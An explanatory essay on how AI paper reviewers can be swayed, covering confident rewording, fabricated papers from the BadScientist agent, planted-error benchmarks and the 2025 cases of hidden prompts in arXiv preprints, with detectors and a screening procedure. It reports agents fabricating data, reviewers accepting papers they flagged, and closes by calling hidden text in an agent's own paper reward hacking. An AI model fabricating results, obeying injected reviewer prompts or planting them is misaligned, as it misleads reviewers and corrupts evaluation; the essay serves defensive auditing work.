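Rewriting a whole paper changes many things at once, so Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, tried to isolate two of them. They had Claude Opus 5 write four versions of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected. One pair of versions differed in confidence, and the other pair, which contained no grammatical errors, differed in features that linguists associate with native and non-native English, such as range of vocabulary. Six reviewing models from different families then scored the versions one at a time.

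Confident wording had a strong effect in the same direction across the models. Native or non-native style had a much smaller effect, which varied from model to model. This is mildly reassuring for researchers who write in a second language and for anyone comparing agents whose range of English differs slightly.

The gap in scores between the confident and cautious versions could be mainly a penalty for very heavy hedging, not a reward for confidence, because the cautious versions differed much more from the originals. The original papers contained 1.5 hedges and 1.9 boosters (words that stress certainty) per 1,000 words. The confident versions stayed fairly close to that, with 0.8 hedges and 3.2 boosters. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges, about nine times as many as the originals, and 0.7 boosters.

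This would also reconcile the result with the extra hedging in the laundered papers. A net gain of 23 hedging words is about three per 1,000 in a 7,500-word paper, a typical length for an ICLR submission. The comparison is rough because the two groups counted different lists of words, but the laundered papers clearly had much less hedging added. A reviewer can accept a few qualifications and still mark down a paper that qualifies nearly every claim.

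Hedging may also change a paper's content, because saying that a result "appears" to hold is a weaker claim than saying that it holds. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the rewriter not to change the scope of claims or the evidence for them, then checked the results with AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency with a maximum of 1. The confident versions scored 0.965 and the cautious ones 0.895. With the hedges and boosters removed, the cautious versions scored 0.935, so most of the paper's content had survived, though perhaps not all. Still, both versions had the same experiments and tables, and a reviewer that judged the evidence independently should not have needed to rely on the paper's tone.

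### Whether polish is improvement

Researchers generally agree that rewriting can raise AI scores, but they disagree about what the rise means. *XtraGPT* (2025), which presents a tool for revising papers, had The AI Scientist's reviewer score 54 papers before and after text revision. The average rating for contribution rose from 2.92 to 3.15 on a scale of 1 to 4. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), the average AI score of human-written papers rose from 5.66 to 6.02 after a first revision. *XtraGPT* treats the increase as evidence that its tool improves papers, while Baumann and colleagues treat a similar increase as evidence that the reviewer is easy to game.

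A clearer version of a paper may deserve its higher score, because a clear paper is more useful to its readers and a muddled abstract can hide a good result.

Baumann and colleagues reply that laundering is automatic and unsupervised, and that it adapts the text to the AI reviewer's preferences without adding substance. They say that authors who submit such text risk plagiarism and misconduct, because they are responsible for everything in the paper. They also argue that even if laundering made papers clearer, it would make them more uniform. The abstracts and introductions of their laundered papers had an average similarity of 0.529, compared with 0.497 for the originals. These are good reasons to object to laundering as a practice, but most of them do not bear on whether the higher score is deserved, because an unsupervised rewrite could break authorship rules and still be easier to follow.

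Li and colleagues have more direct evidence. When their new abstracts succeeded, the ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than the rating for presentation, which should have risen most if better presentation were the whole explanation. They also measured how predictable each abstract was to GPT-2 XL, an older language model, as a rough test of fluency. The most effective strategy produced abstracts that were slightly less predictable than the originals, so they conclude that fluency was not the cause. This second argument is weaker, because a specific sentence can be both clearer and harder to predict than a vague one. The first is not decisive either, because an abstract that states plainly what the experiments show might help a reader notice evidence for the paper's soundness.

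Human readers also respond to polish. In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2022) had 30 economists judge papers by doctoral students. Each economist read five papers in their original form and five others after language editing. The economists rated the edited papers 0.4 points higher on an 11-point scale and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference, according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Writing Matters* (2022). The gain in rating is almost the same size as the 0.45 points in the laundering experiment.

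The two numbers do not measure quite the same thing. In the economics study, editing had the largest effect on badly written papers, and it was not aimed at any particular reader's criticisms. Conversable Economist's *better writing is perceived as better thinking* (2024) notes that the study asked the economists to spend less than eight minutes on each paper. Hurried readers probably rely more on the prose. But the result rules out the assumption that a human panel would give the original and polished versions the same score.

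*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the closest study to a direct comparison for machine learning papers. It describes a system that revises a paper's text to raise its score on criteria chosen to predict citations, with instructions not to alter any experimental results. Readers with doctorates in machine learning compared revised papers with the originals and preferred the revision in 287 of 364 pairs, or 79%. This is good evidence that automated rewriting can produce text that experts like better, but it doesn't measure how much better. A revision could win 79% of comparisons by being slightly clearer each time, and deserve a score increase of no more than a tenth of a point. The laundered papers were also produced by a different rewriting system, so the result does not show that people would prefer them.

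Readers in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) were less enthusiastic. They compared scientific texts with versions paraphrased by language models and preferred the human original for a substantial share of the texts. They disagreed most about which version seemed trustworthy or authentic, with some clearly favouring the human texts and others the paraphrases.

Blind human scores of both versions would do the most to settle the dispute. Human reviewers would score the originals and the rewrites on the AI reviewer's form without knowing which was which, and none would see both versions of a paper. The average rise in the AI score minus the average rise in the human score is the part of the rise that human reviewers would not endorse. If human scores rose by as much as AI scores, the AI reviewer would at least be no easier to sway than people. Separate ratings for clarity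 and soundness would help to show whether people were rewarding better explanation or were being misled too.

Neither Baumann and colleagues nor Li and colleagues collected such scores. Baumann and colleagues had AI reviewers assess their own manuscript and printed the results. The GPT-5.1 review gave the manuscript 8 out of 10 and listed the lack of a blind human evaluation among its weaknesses.

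A study with human reviewers would be expensive because it would need many reviews. Assuming that human scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and given a correlation of 0.18 between two reviewers of the same paper, the difference between one reviewer's score for the original and another's for the rewrite has a standard deviation of √(2 × 2² × (1 − 0.18)), or about 2.6 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true human gain of 0.45 at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 250 such pairs, or 500 full reviews. Blinding the reviewers would also be difficult. Most participants in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* guessed which text a model had helped to write from clues such as punctuation and uniform sentence length, although they were not very certain. Reviewers might also recognize a paper that is already online.

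Anyone who runs a research agent can probably afford the automated half of the test. Rewriting 60 of the agent's papers at $0.25 each costs about $15, plus the cost of the reviews. The average gain is how much rewriting raises the score with that particular reviewer. If a new version of the agent beats the old one by less than this gain, better wording alone could account for its lead.

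## Testing whether the reviewer marks down unsupported claims

A reviewer that adds half a point for better wording could still be useful if it deducts several points for missing evidence. This penalty matters even if research agents don't set out to deceive. *SciIntegrity-Bench*, a benchmark summarized in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026), gives agents 33 tasks that they can complete only through misconduct. Removing explicit pressure to finish the task reduced undisclosed fabrication, but agents still generated synthetic data.

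A tester can give the reviewer whole papers with invented results, or insert known errors into real papers and compare the reviews.

### Papers written without experiments

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, adapted The AI Scientist into an agent that writes papers without doing any research. They removed the experiments and used GPT-5 as the writer. For each of 25 machine learning topics, the agent invented data, plotted them and wrote a complete paper around them. It did this four times per topic under each of six instructions, producing about 100 papers per instruction. Five of the instructions each named one way to make a paper look convincing, and the sixth combined all five.

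Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed every paper, and the panel's score was the average of their scores. Jiang and colleagues used 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 to set two thresholds for acceptance. The stricter threshold, 7, brought the panel's acceptance rate closest to the conference's 31.7%. The other, 6.667, was the lowest at which papers with that score or higher had at least an estimated 50% chance of being accepted by people. Each model gives a whole-number score, so the two thresholds (21/3 and 20/3) differ by a single point from one reviewer.

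| What the writer was told to do | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.667 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim very large gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Choose flattering comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Add elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polish the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Include a proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
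| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Papers claiming very large gains did best, and at the stricter threshold the panel accepted them at more than twice the 31.7% rate set for real submissions. Papers with flattering comparisons or a flawed proof did about as well as real submissions. The panel accepted 44.0% of the papers that relied on polish alone, which is not far above 31.7% given the sampling error. Jiang and colleagues calculate that calibrating on 200 papers could put the panel's acceptance rate off by up to 11 points. Even the lowest rate in the table is a failure, because none of these papers reported a real experiment.

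The rates do not show how much each strategy added, because the experiment had no comparison set of invented papers written without any of the strategies. Plain fabrication might have done as well as polished fabrication. Papers claiming very large gains may also have succeeded because the reviewers took the numbers at face value, and a real improvement of that size would be important.

Human reviewers usually take numbers at face value too. Jiang and colleagues did not ask people to judge the papers. However, *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which presents a method for detecting fabricated results tables, reports that people had difficulty telling its invented papers from real ones. The failure may therefore come partly from reviewing a manuscript without seeing the work behind it.

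Adding more reviewers of the same kind would not have helped, because averaging reduces only their random errors. Jiang and colleagues put a limit on how often such errors change the panel's decision. If *M* independent reviewers score on a scale from *a* to *b*, each with variance σ², then

Pr(*ŷ* ≠ *y*\*) ≤ exp[−*M*γ² / (2σ² + ⅔(*b* − *a*)γ)],

where *ŷ* is the panel's decision, *y*\* is the decision it would reach if all random noise averaged out, and γ is the distance between the noise-free score and the threshold. The bound shrinks quickly as *M* grows, but if these models would give an invented paper 8 on average, a larger panel makes its acceptance more certain.

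### Raising a concern and accepting anyway

Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-5 identify which reviews raised concerns about integrity. Most of the concerns came from o3, which raised them for 25.9% to 50.6% of papers, depending on the set. The other two models did so for at most 8.2% of the papers in any set.

They then counted how often a reviewer that had raised a concern about a paper still gave it an accepting score, which they call a conflict between concern and acceptance. Depending on the strategy, this happened for 25.8% to 52.0% of the papers o3 had raised a concern about, 0% to 75.0% for GPT-4.1, and 50.0% to 100% for o4-mini.

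The figures for o4-mini look the most alarming but are the least reliable. Its low flagging rates imply that each share is based on only two to seven papers, and GPT-4.1's shares are based on one to seven. The evidence is strongest for o3, which flagged between about 22 and 44 papers in each set and gave accepting scores to about a third of them overall. This is a serious failure, because a reviewer that suspects invented results should not recommend the paper.

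The concern may still have lowered the score. Testing this would require comparing o3's acceptance rates for flagged and unflagged papers, but the published table covers only flagged ones. If o3 accepted two thirds of the papers it did not flag, a concern would have halved a paper's chances of acceptance. Some integrity concerns may also be mild doubts that deserve only a small penalty.

An audit of an automated reviewer needs to cover the written review as well as the score, because a developer who keeps only the score will miss some of the warnings in the text.

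### Asking for an integrity check

As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues tried telling the reviewer models to look for fabrication. They tested this on 50 real ICLR 2025 submissions and 50 of their invented papers. Besides writing the usual review, each model had to label the paper as supported or at risk of fabrication and quote evidence for its label.

The share of papers that drew an integrity concern from at least one reviewer rose from 57.3% to 86.0%. But the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44% at the higher threshold and from 37% to 58% at the lower one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models' warnings are only weakly connected to their scores.

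The rise in acceptances does not show that asking for a check helps fabricated papers, because the published figures combine real papers with invented ones. At the stricter threshold, the panel accepted 16 more papers, but the figures do not show how many of those were invented. The check made the reviewer better if all 16 were real, and much worse if all 16 were invented.

The integrity concerns have a similar problem. Even before the change, the reviewers raised them for 57.3% of this mixed set, more than for any of the six invented sets in the main experiment, which averaged about 37%. If the reviewers raised concerns about the 50 invented papers here at that average rate, they must have raised them for roughly three quarters of the real papers. An integrity concern would then not be a sign of fabrication. The sample may have been unusual, but a breakdown by type of paper would have shown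 whether the real papers drew more concerns.

Jiang and colleagues do separate the two types when they report the labels. They tested a second remedy, in which the model skips the review and gives only the label.

| Model and task | Invented papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, review and check | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3, check only | 98.0% | 84.0% | 57% |
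| o4-mini, review and check | 0% | 8.0% | 46% |
| o4-mini, check only | 64.0% | 74.0% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1, review and check | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, check only | 24.0% | 12.0% | 56% |

With 100 papers, guessing would usually get between 40% and 60% of the labels right, so only o3's labels in the combined task were clearly better than chance. When o3 was asked only to look for fabrication, it flagged almost every paper. o4-mini flagged real papers more often than fabricated ones in both tasks.

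Jiang and colleagues recommend that a flagged paper not receive an accepting score unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. If o3's labels from the combined task were used as flags, this rule would have blocked about four fifths of the invented papers and nearly half of the real ones. In a batch where one paper in ten is invented, only about 17% of the flags would be correct. Such flags could help decide which papers to investigate first, but they are too unreliable to justify rejecting a paper.

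Making the reviewer harsher is another simple remedy, but it probably does little for this problem. Li, Wang and colleagues found that a strict reviewing protocol lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not consistently change how much rhetoric affected the scores. This is only indirect evidence of how a strict reviewer treats unsupported claims.

### How far these results apply

BadScientist probably understates what a research agent could achieve by trying several versions of a paper and keeping the one that scores best. The writer had no information about the reviewers and never revised a paper in response to their scores. Jiang and colleagues also ruled out hidden instructions in the manuscript.

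The reviewers read each paper once and could not search the literature or run code. They were also 2025 models, and nobody appears to have published a replication with 2026 models, so the acceptance rates are not reliable estimates for a current reviewer.

These findings still bear on published results, because The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer runs on o4-mini, the model that gave the invented papers the highest scores in this experiment and raised concerns about very few of them. Its instructions and its panel of five reviews differ from those Jiang and colleagues used, so its acceptance rate for invented papers could be higher or lower.

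### Planting errors in real papers

A flaw lowers a score only if the reviewer notices it and gives it some weight. Testers can check these two steps separately by planting an error in a real paper, because they then know what is wrong and have the original for comparison.

Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah ran an early version of this test in *ReviewerGPT?* (2023). They wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with one deliberate error. One paper claimed that searching a sorted list of *m* numbers takes at least about √*m* comparisons in the worst case, although binary search needs only about log *m*. According to the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), the model found seven of the 13 errors.

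Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested how faulty logic in a paper affects the whole review, including the score. They used a language model to create 391 versions with faulty logic from 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing. Some versions turned a correlation into a causal claim or dropped the conditions under which a finding held. Others added a conclusion that the experiments did not support, such as "an even greater improvement of 7%" where the measured improvement was 5%. A third type weakened a result so that it no longer justified the conclusion.

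They also made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout. Automated reviews vary a lot even when the science stays the same. The points raised in reviews of the original and of a harmlessly edited version overlapped by only 27% to 57%, depending on the reviewer. A drop in score after a damaging edit therefore means little unless it is larger than the usual change after a harmless one.

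It did not. None of the automated reviewers changed its score, its tone or its number of comments on soundness significantly more after damaging edits than after harmless ones. Dycke and Gurevych expressed the size of the effect as

*z* = |Δ<sub>damaging</sub> − Δ<sub>harmless</sub>| / σ<sub>harmless</sub>,

where each Δ is the average change from the review of the original and σ is the standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits. Averaged over the three measures, *z* was between 0.018 and 0.126 for the real reviewers. For a simulated reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score, it was 1.702, so the test could detect a proper response.

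Some of the edits may have been too small to deserve a lower score. Human annotators judged that 90.2% of a sample of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but they often disagreed about this. A reviewer might also reasonably overlook one overstated sentence in an otherwise good paper. The automated reviewers ran on models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, which are no longer current.

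Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, answers the first of these objections by using errors that a careful reader could verify. He planted 145 of them in 55 ICLR 2026 submissions and left the contradicting evidence in place. For example, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results showed 2.25. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, detected 12.1% of the errors in normal reviews and 22.2% when instructed to cross-check the claims. In normal reviews, neither model detected any reversed trends, such as a sentence reporting that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising.

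These two models gave high scores even to weak papers, so their scores were unlikely to show much of a penalty. Both gave average scores between 7.0 and 8.1 to every group of unaltered papers, including clear rejections that human reviewers had scored 3.4 on average. Giving the models the papers' figures raised the scores further and reduced the number of errors they found. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given. Both models are older and weaker than those a developer would choose today, and Alharbi does not report how much the planted errors changed the scores.

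### What newer models notice

Newer models find many more planted errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, inserted errors into papers from eight fields and asked several systems to list the problems they found. On a subset of 24 papers, with a single prompt, GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors and Claude Opus 4.7 found 54.3%. GPT-5.5 found 71.6% when run through OpenAIReview, an open-source system that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims.

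The system did best on the errors most relevant here, finding 83.3% of false claims and 85.2% of errors in experimental design or analysis. It found only 47.3% of small changes to the mathematics. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous, so some of the misses may not be real failures.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, and the weakest system, a commercial product called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but combining different models did. An operator who wants to find more errors should therefore pay for a second model before a second run of the first.

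The rise from 12% to about 70% cannot be attributed to better models alone. The rate also depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. Current models found nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so he had to make the set harder. The instructions matter too. Alharbi asked for a review with a score, while Nguyen and colleagues asked for a list of problems. *FLAWS* (2025), another benchmark of planted errors, also asks models to look specifically for errors because earlier work found this more effective than asking for a general review. A reviewer that has to fill in a conference form may notice less than the same model would if its only task were to find mistakes.

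A long list of problems will also include false alarms, which neither benchmark counts. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors in Litvak's ten papers but made 512 comments, though some of the other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers. Nguyen and colleagues offered OpenAIReview to the public and examined 283 comments that users had downvoted. An AI judge classified 38.5% of them as false positives.

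Human reviewers also miss many flaws. *PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) pooled the flaws that human and AI reviewers had found in conference papers and kept those that an AI judge confirmed. Human reviewers had found 34.3% of the critical ones, while Reviewer2, a system trained to write reviews, had found 59.1%. Reviewer2 also responded most strongly to faulty logic in Dycke and Gurevych's test, but its *z* was only 0.126. Evidently, a system can list many flaws even if its overall judgment depends little on whether a paper's reasoning is sound.

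### Whether a noticed flaw lowers the score

The two benchmarks with the newest models measure reviewers' comments, not their scores, so they don't test whether a reviewer that finds an unsupported claim also lowers the paper's score. GPT-5.5 might find such a claim and still give the paper a 7, as o3 did with about a third of the invented papers it flagged.

Older studies disagree about how much language-model reviewers penalize flaws in a paper. In *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024), language models gave lower scores to papers with planted flaws, most clearly when the flaw was overclaiming. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) found that the penalties were often mild and not statistically significant. The reviewer in that study sometimes treated missing method details as a presentation problem when they should have counted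 against soundness.

The result on overclaiming seems to contradict BadScientist, where the boldest claims earned the most acceptances. This is probably because the two experiments created different kinds of unsupported claim. When a tester exaggerates the claims of a real paper, the original results remain, and a reviewer can see that they don't support the new claims. BadScientist's writer invented results to match its claims, so the paper appeared to support them.

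This difference limits what any error-insertion test can show about research agents. Most planted errors contradict something else in the paper, and Alharbi made sure his did. But an agent that makes up a dataset can produce a table, a figure and an abstract that agree perfectly. The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test point to the same weakness. All were omissions, including a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Nothing in the remaining text was wrong, so a reviewer had to look for what was missing.

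An operator can test for both kinds of failure using papers whose results are known to be genuine. Each paper needs three altered copies: one with harmless edits, one in which a claim contradicts the results, and one in which an important result has been changed consistently throughout. The reviewer scores the original and all three copies several times, and the operator records whether each review mentions the problem and how far the score falls below the harmless copy's. If the reviews don't mention the contradiction, the reviewer is not reading closely enough. If they mention it but the score doesn't fall, the way the score is produced needs to change. A reviewer that fails only on the third copy may be doing as well as it can with only the manuscript.

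## Screening papers for hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Everything that swayed the reviewers in these tests was visible on the page, so a careful person could have objected to it. Authors can also hide instructions to a language-model reviewer in text that people cannot see. Such a hidden prompt can raise a paper's score without any change to the research or the visible text. In 2025, journalists and researchers found hidden prompts in real papers.

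### The July 2025 reports

The first report of these hidden instructions was Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025), published on 1 July. Its reporters found hidden prompts in 17 arXiv preprints, most of them in computer science. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, the National University of Singapore and Columbia University in the United States. Each prompt was written in white or extremely small type, ran to one to three sentences, and asked AI tools for a favourable review.

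*Nature* published its own count ten days later. It found 18 preprints whose authors named 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The number of institutions is probably higher than Nikkei's because Nikkei counted only those of the lead authors. *Nature* also reported that the practice may have started with a November 2024 social media post, in which an Nvidia research scientist suggested that authors getting harsh AI reviews might hide guidance for the model in their papers.

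Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched arXiv on 7 July for known hidden-prompt phrases and found 18 papers that contained them. He sorted the prompts into four types. Ten papers contained a request for a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, with a list of strengths to praise and instructions to mention only minor weaknesses.

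The 18 papers contained only six different hidden texts, and seven papers used the same one word for word. Lin thinks this points more to authors copying from one another than to individually planned deception.

Lin found no such text on four other preprint servers or in published papers he searched through Google Scholar. He calls his count a lower bound, because an author can submit a version with the hidden text to a conference and remove the text before posting the paper publicly. A search for known phrases also misses prompts that are worded differently.

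An associate professor at KAIST who co-authored one of the papers called the hidden text inappropriate and told Nikkei that the authors would withdraw the paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). KAIST said it had not known about the prompts, did not tolerate them, and would draw up guidelines on AI use.

The National University of Singapore also called the practice inappropriate. According to The Star's *‘Give a positive review’* (2025), a university spokesperson said the authors had withdrawn their paper from peer review and corrected the online versions. But arXiv keeps earlier versions of each paper, and version 2 still contained the hidden text on 10 July.

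### Why a model may obey the paper

An automated reviewer receives its instructions and the paper as one stream of text. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI use in peer review, notes that many services join the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the document. The model has to infer from context which sentences are instructions and which are material to review. Developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, but this learned tendency can fail. Security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection because the attacker reaches the model through a document rather than the chat window.

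Hiding instructions in a PDF works because the file stores characters separately from their appearance. A person sees only the displayed page, while a program that extracts the text usually collects the characters whatever their colour or size. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) tested this with common parsing tools and chat services and found that hidden prompts could reach the model as ordinary text.

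In tests, hidden instructions have often raised AI review scores. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (Zhao, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in both commercial and open models.

The reviewer's own instructions may offer some protection. Lin saw no effect from hidden prompts when he asked a model for negative or critical comments. However, Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective* reports that the Dutch news agency HOP concluded from an informal test that a hidden prompt does work. An automated reviewer normally has to list a paper's strengths and score it, so an operator cannot simply adopt Lin's request and assume that hidden prompts will have no effect.

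### The claim that the text was a trap

Not all the authors apologized. A Waseda professor who co-authored one of the papers told Nikkei that the text was "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences forbid reviewers to have AI evaluate papers, so on this view the text can affect only a review that already breaks the rules. In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025), one author wrote that "nothing happens if no one breaks the rules" and compared the text to hot sauce put in your own lunch to catch a colleague who steals it.

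Authors who defend hidden prompts as traps for reviewers who use AI have a reasonable complaint, since a careless AI review may lose them a publication and leave them little chance of redress. But prompts that ask for a favourable review reward the author instead of punishing the reviewer. They are also poor traps, because a very favourable review does not prove that the reviewer used AI, and an author who received one would have to report it and perhaps lose an acceptance.

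Lin makes a similar objection. He argues that a genuine trap would ask for something that exposes AI use without helping the author, such as a review of a completely different paper. Some authors have set such traps. In *PhantomLint*, Murray (2025) found a preprint whose hidden text asked AI reviewers to include an unusual phrase and otherwise leave the review unchanged.

Such markers can work well. Lin cites a 98.6% success rate for hidden instructions, which the first version of Lin's paper attributes to a paper on detecting AI-written reviews, co-authored by Nihar Shah. The figure therefore probably measures how often a marker appeared in the review, not the share of papers whose scores rose.

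ICML drew the same distinction in a statement added to its *Publication Ethics* on 11 July 2025. It classed hidden prompts meant to obtain a favourable review from a language model as scientific misconduct, but accepted hidden text meant to detect AI use. ICML had banned reviewers from using language models to write reviews that year, but said that this did not excuse authors who hid such prompts. It compared the practice to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though the reviewer is not supposed to accept it.

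Hidden instructions are not excused by the fact that they affect only reviewers who break the rules, since the same is true of bribes. What an author intended is a separate question. The instruction's wording is usually the best evidence of intent, and a request for praise is hard to explain as a way to detect rule-breaking reviewers.

ICML learned about hidden prompts in submissions only after it had decided which papers to accept. A preliminary investigation found them in a handful of accepted papers. ICML contacted the authors and reported them to its oversight committee and board, but did not reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away and authors had probably made travel arrangements. The current rules, in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, are stricter and allow the conference to reject all of an author's submissions.

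In the first version of his paper, Lin called hiding instructions for AI reviewers a new form of research misconduct and said that the wording of the instructions showed an intent to manipulate. In the version published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026, he calls it a "questionable research practice", a less serious category that describes what the authors did without presuming their motives. He still considers it a breach of publication ethics, whether or not it works.

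### A screening procedure

Screening should start with the original PDF, before any program converts it to text. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, point out that conversion can discard the text's colour, size and position, which can show that it was hidden from human readers. When they ran PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for injected instructions, on extracted text, it detected only about 25% of the hidden prompts. This matters for designs like the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which starts by converting the paper to text.

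Murray's tool, PhantomLint, detects hidden prompts by comparing the text extracted from a paper's file with the text visible on the page. It first looks for passages that resemble any of ten phrases typical of hidden prompts. It then makes an image of the part of the page where each passage should appear and uses optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the image back into text. Words that are in the file but missing from the image are probably hidden. The tool reports only text that is both suspicious and hidden, so a paper that openly discusses hidden prompts should not trigger it.

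This check does not depend on how the author hid the text. PhantomLint caught all 26 test documents that Murray had made using a range of hiding methods. But it checks only passages that resemble its ten phrases. An operator could have it compare every passage, but OCR mistakes would then cause more false alarms. PhantomLint also misses instructions that people can see, such as a sentence in ordinary type deep in an appendix.

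**A program can check the colour, size and position of every piece of text in the file** and flag anything that matches the background, is too small to read or lies outside the page. This check is quick and would catch the white and tiny text that Nikkei described. It misses text hidden in other ways, such as underneath an image, and it can flag harmless text, such as very small labels in a figure.

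A PDF's structure alone is weak evidence that the file contains a hidden prompt. Thienpreecha and Subramanian trained two models on structural features, leaving out the meaning of the text, and the models had F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.65. A third of the test files contained a hidden prompt, so flagging every file would also have scored 0.50.

The operator of an AI reviewer can give it only images of a paper's pages, or only the text that OCR reads from those images. This removes most hidden text, even if nobody has detected it. Very faint text may survive, because software can sometimes read what people cannot. Murray's OCR program picked up almost-white text on a white page, so he had to blur low-contrast areas before running OCR. OCR may also garble equations or unusual characters, and the reviewer might then criticize the paper for errors that are not in it.

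Cleaning the text also leaves the operator unaware that anyone tried to influence the reviewer, so it should be done after the other two checks, not instead of them. None of the three checks deals with rewriting in the paper's visible text.

### How well detectors work

Two of the detectors in the table combine several kinds of evidence. Thienpreecha and Subramanian's best detector uses both the PDF's structure and its extracted text. Zhao and colleagues split a paper into passages, search them for matches to a library of known attacks, and have a language model judge whether each match is a real instruction or only a discussion of one.

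| Detector | Hidden prompts found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Murray: text compared with page | 113 of 113 real documents | 3 of 3,257 ICML 2025 papers |
| Thienpreecha and Subramanian: structure and text | 971 of 973 generated PDFs | 78 of 1,946 generated PDFs |
| Zhao and colleagues: passage search | 17 of 17 real papers | 0% |
| GPT-4o asked to judge the paper | 11 of 17 real papers | 0% |
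| General moderation service | 0 of 17 real papers | 0% |

The moderation service probably failed because its developers built it to find harmful content, and a request for a good review is not harmful in that sense.

The perfect detection rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because Murray found most of his 113 documents by searching Google for phrases common in hidden prompts, and his tool looks for similar phrases. More than half of those documents were CVs, not papers. The 17 papers come from Lin's list, which contains only six different prompts, so they amount to about six separate tests. Neither sample includes prompts that a search for familiar phrases would miss.

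Zhao and colleagues also tested their method on papers they had altered themselves. Half of the altered papers contained attacks not in the library, which made the test harder. The method found 92.9% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. In the same test, a language model asked to judge whole papers flagged every one, including all the clean ones, so that model's lack of false alarms on the real papers is not very reassuring.

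ICML had found hidden prompts in a handful of accepted papers, but when Murray ran PhantomLint on all 3,257 accepted papers still available online, it found none. The authors may have removed the prompts from their final versions, or the tool may have missed them. PhantomLint's three false alarms all came from OCR errors, two involving non-English characters and one deliberately tiny print.

The generated PDFs in CrackedPDFs are all single pages built from 14 templates, so the results may not carry over to real papers with figures and equations. Thienpreecha and Subramanian also tested the detector on attack types absent from its training data. For one type, it scored the file containing the hidden prompt higher than its harmless counterpart in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. A simpler model that used only words got a perfect score on the main test, but it had partly learned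 to recognize markers that the benchmark's software had added to the hidden text.

False alarms matter because hidden prompts are probably rare. If one in 1,000 of the 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026 contained a hidden prompt, a detector that found them all would correctly flag about 20 papers. With Murray's false alarm rate of 0.092%, it would also flag about 18 papers without one, so roughly half of its flags would be correct. At the 4% rate of the CrackedPDFs detector, it would wrongly flag about 780 papers, and only about one flag in 40 would be correct.

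Even 800 flags would be manageable, because a person can read the flagged text and see whether it is an instruction. Flags for fabricated results are much harder to resolve. The computing time would also be manageable. PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a laptop, so 19,525 papers would take one laptop about 15 days, or 20 laptops less than a day.

A flag also does not show who added the text. To catch reviewers who use AI, conferences now hide their own text in the PDFs they send out, as ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) and The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describe. Anyone screening a conference's copy of a paper should compare it with the submitted file.

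### Hidden text in research agents' papers

Human authors added the hidden text in all the cases that Nikkei, Lin and ICML describe, and none of the three reports a research agent doing so without an instruction. But they looked at preprints and conference submissions, not at agents' drafts, so this is weak evidence that agents never do it. The 2025 episode shows that people will use the method and that some AI reviewers are vulnerable to it, but not how often an agent would try it.

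If the same operator runs both the research agent and the AI reviewer, hidden text can't be defended as a trap for reviewers who break rules against using AI, because no reviewer is breaking a rule. Hidden text in such a system would be reward hacking.

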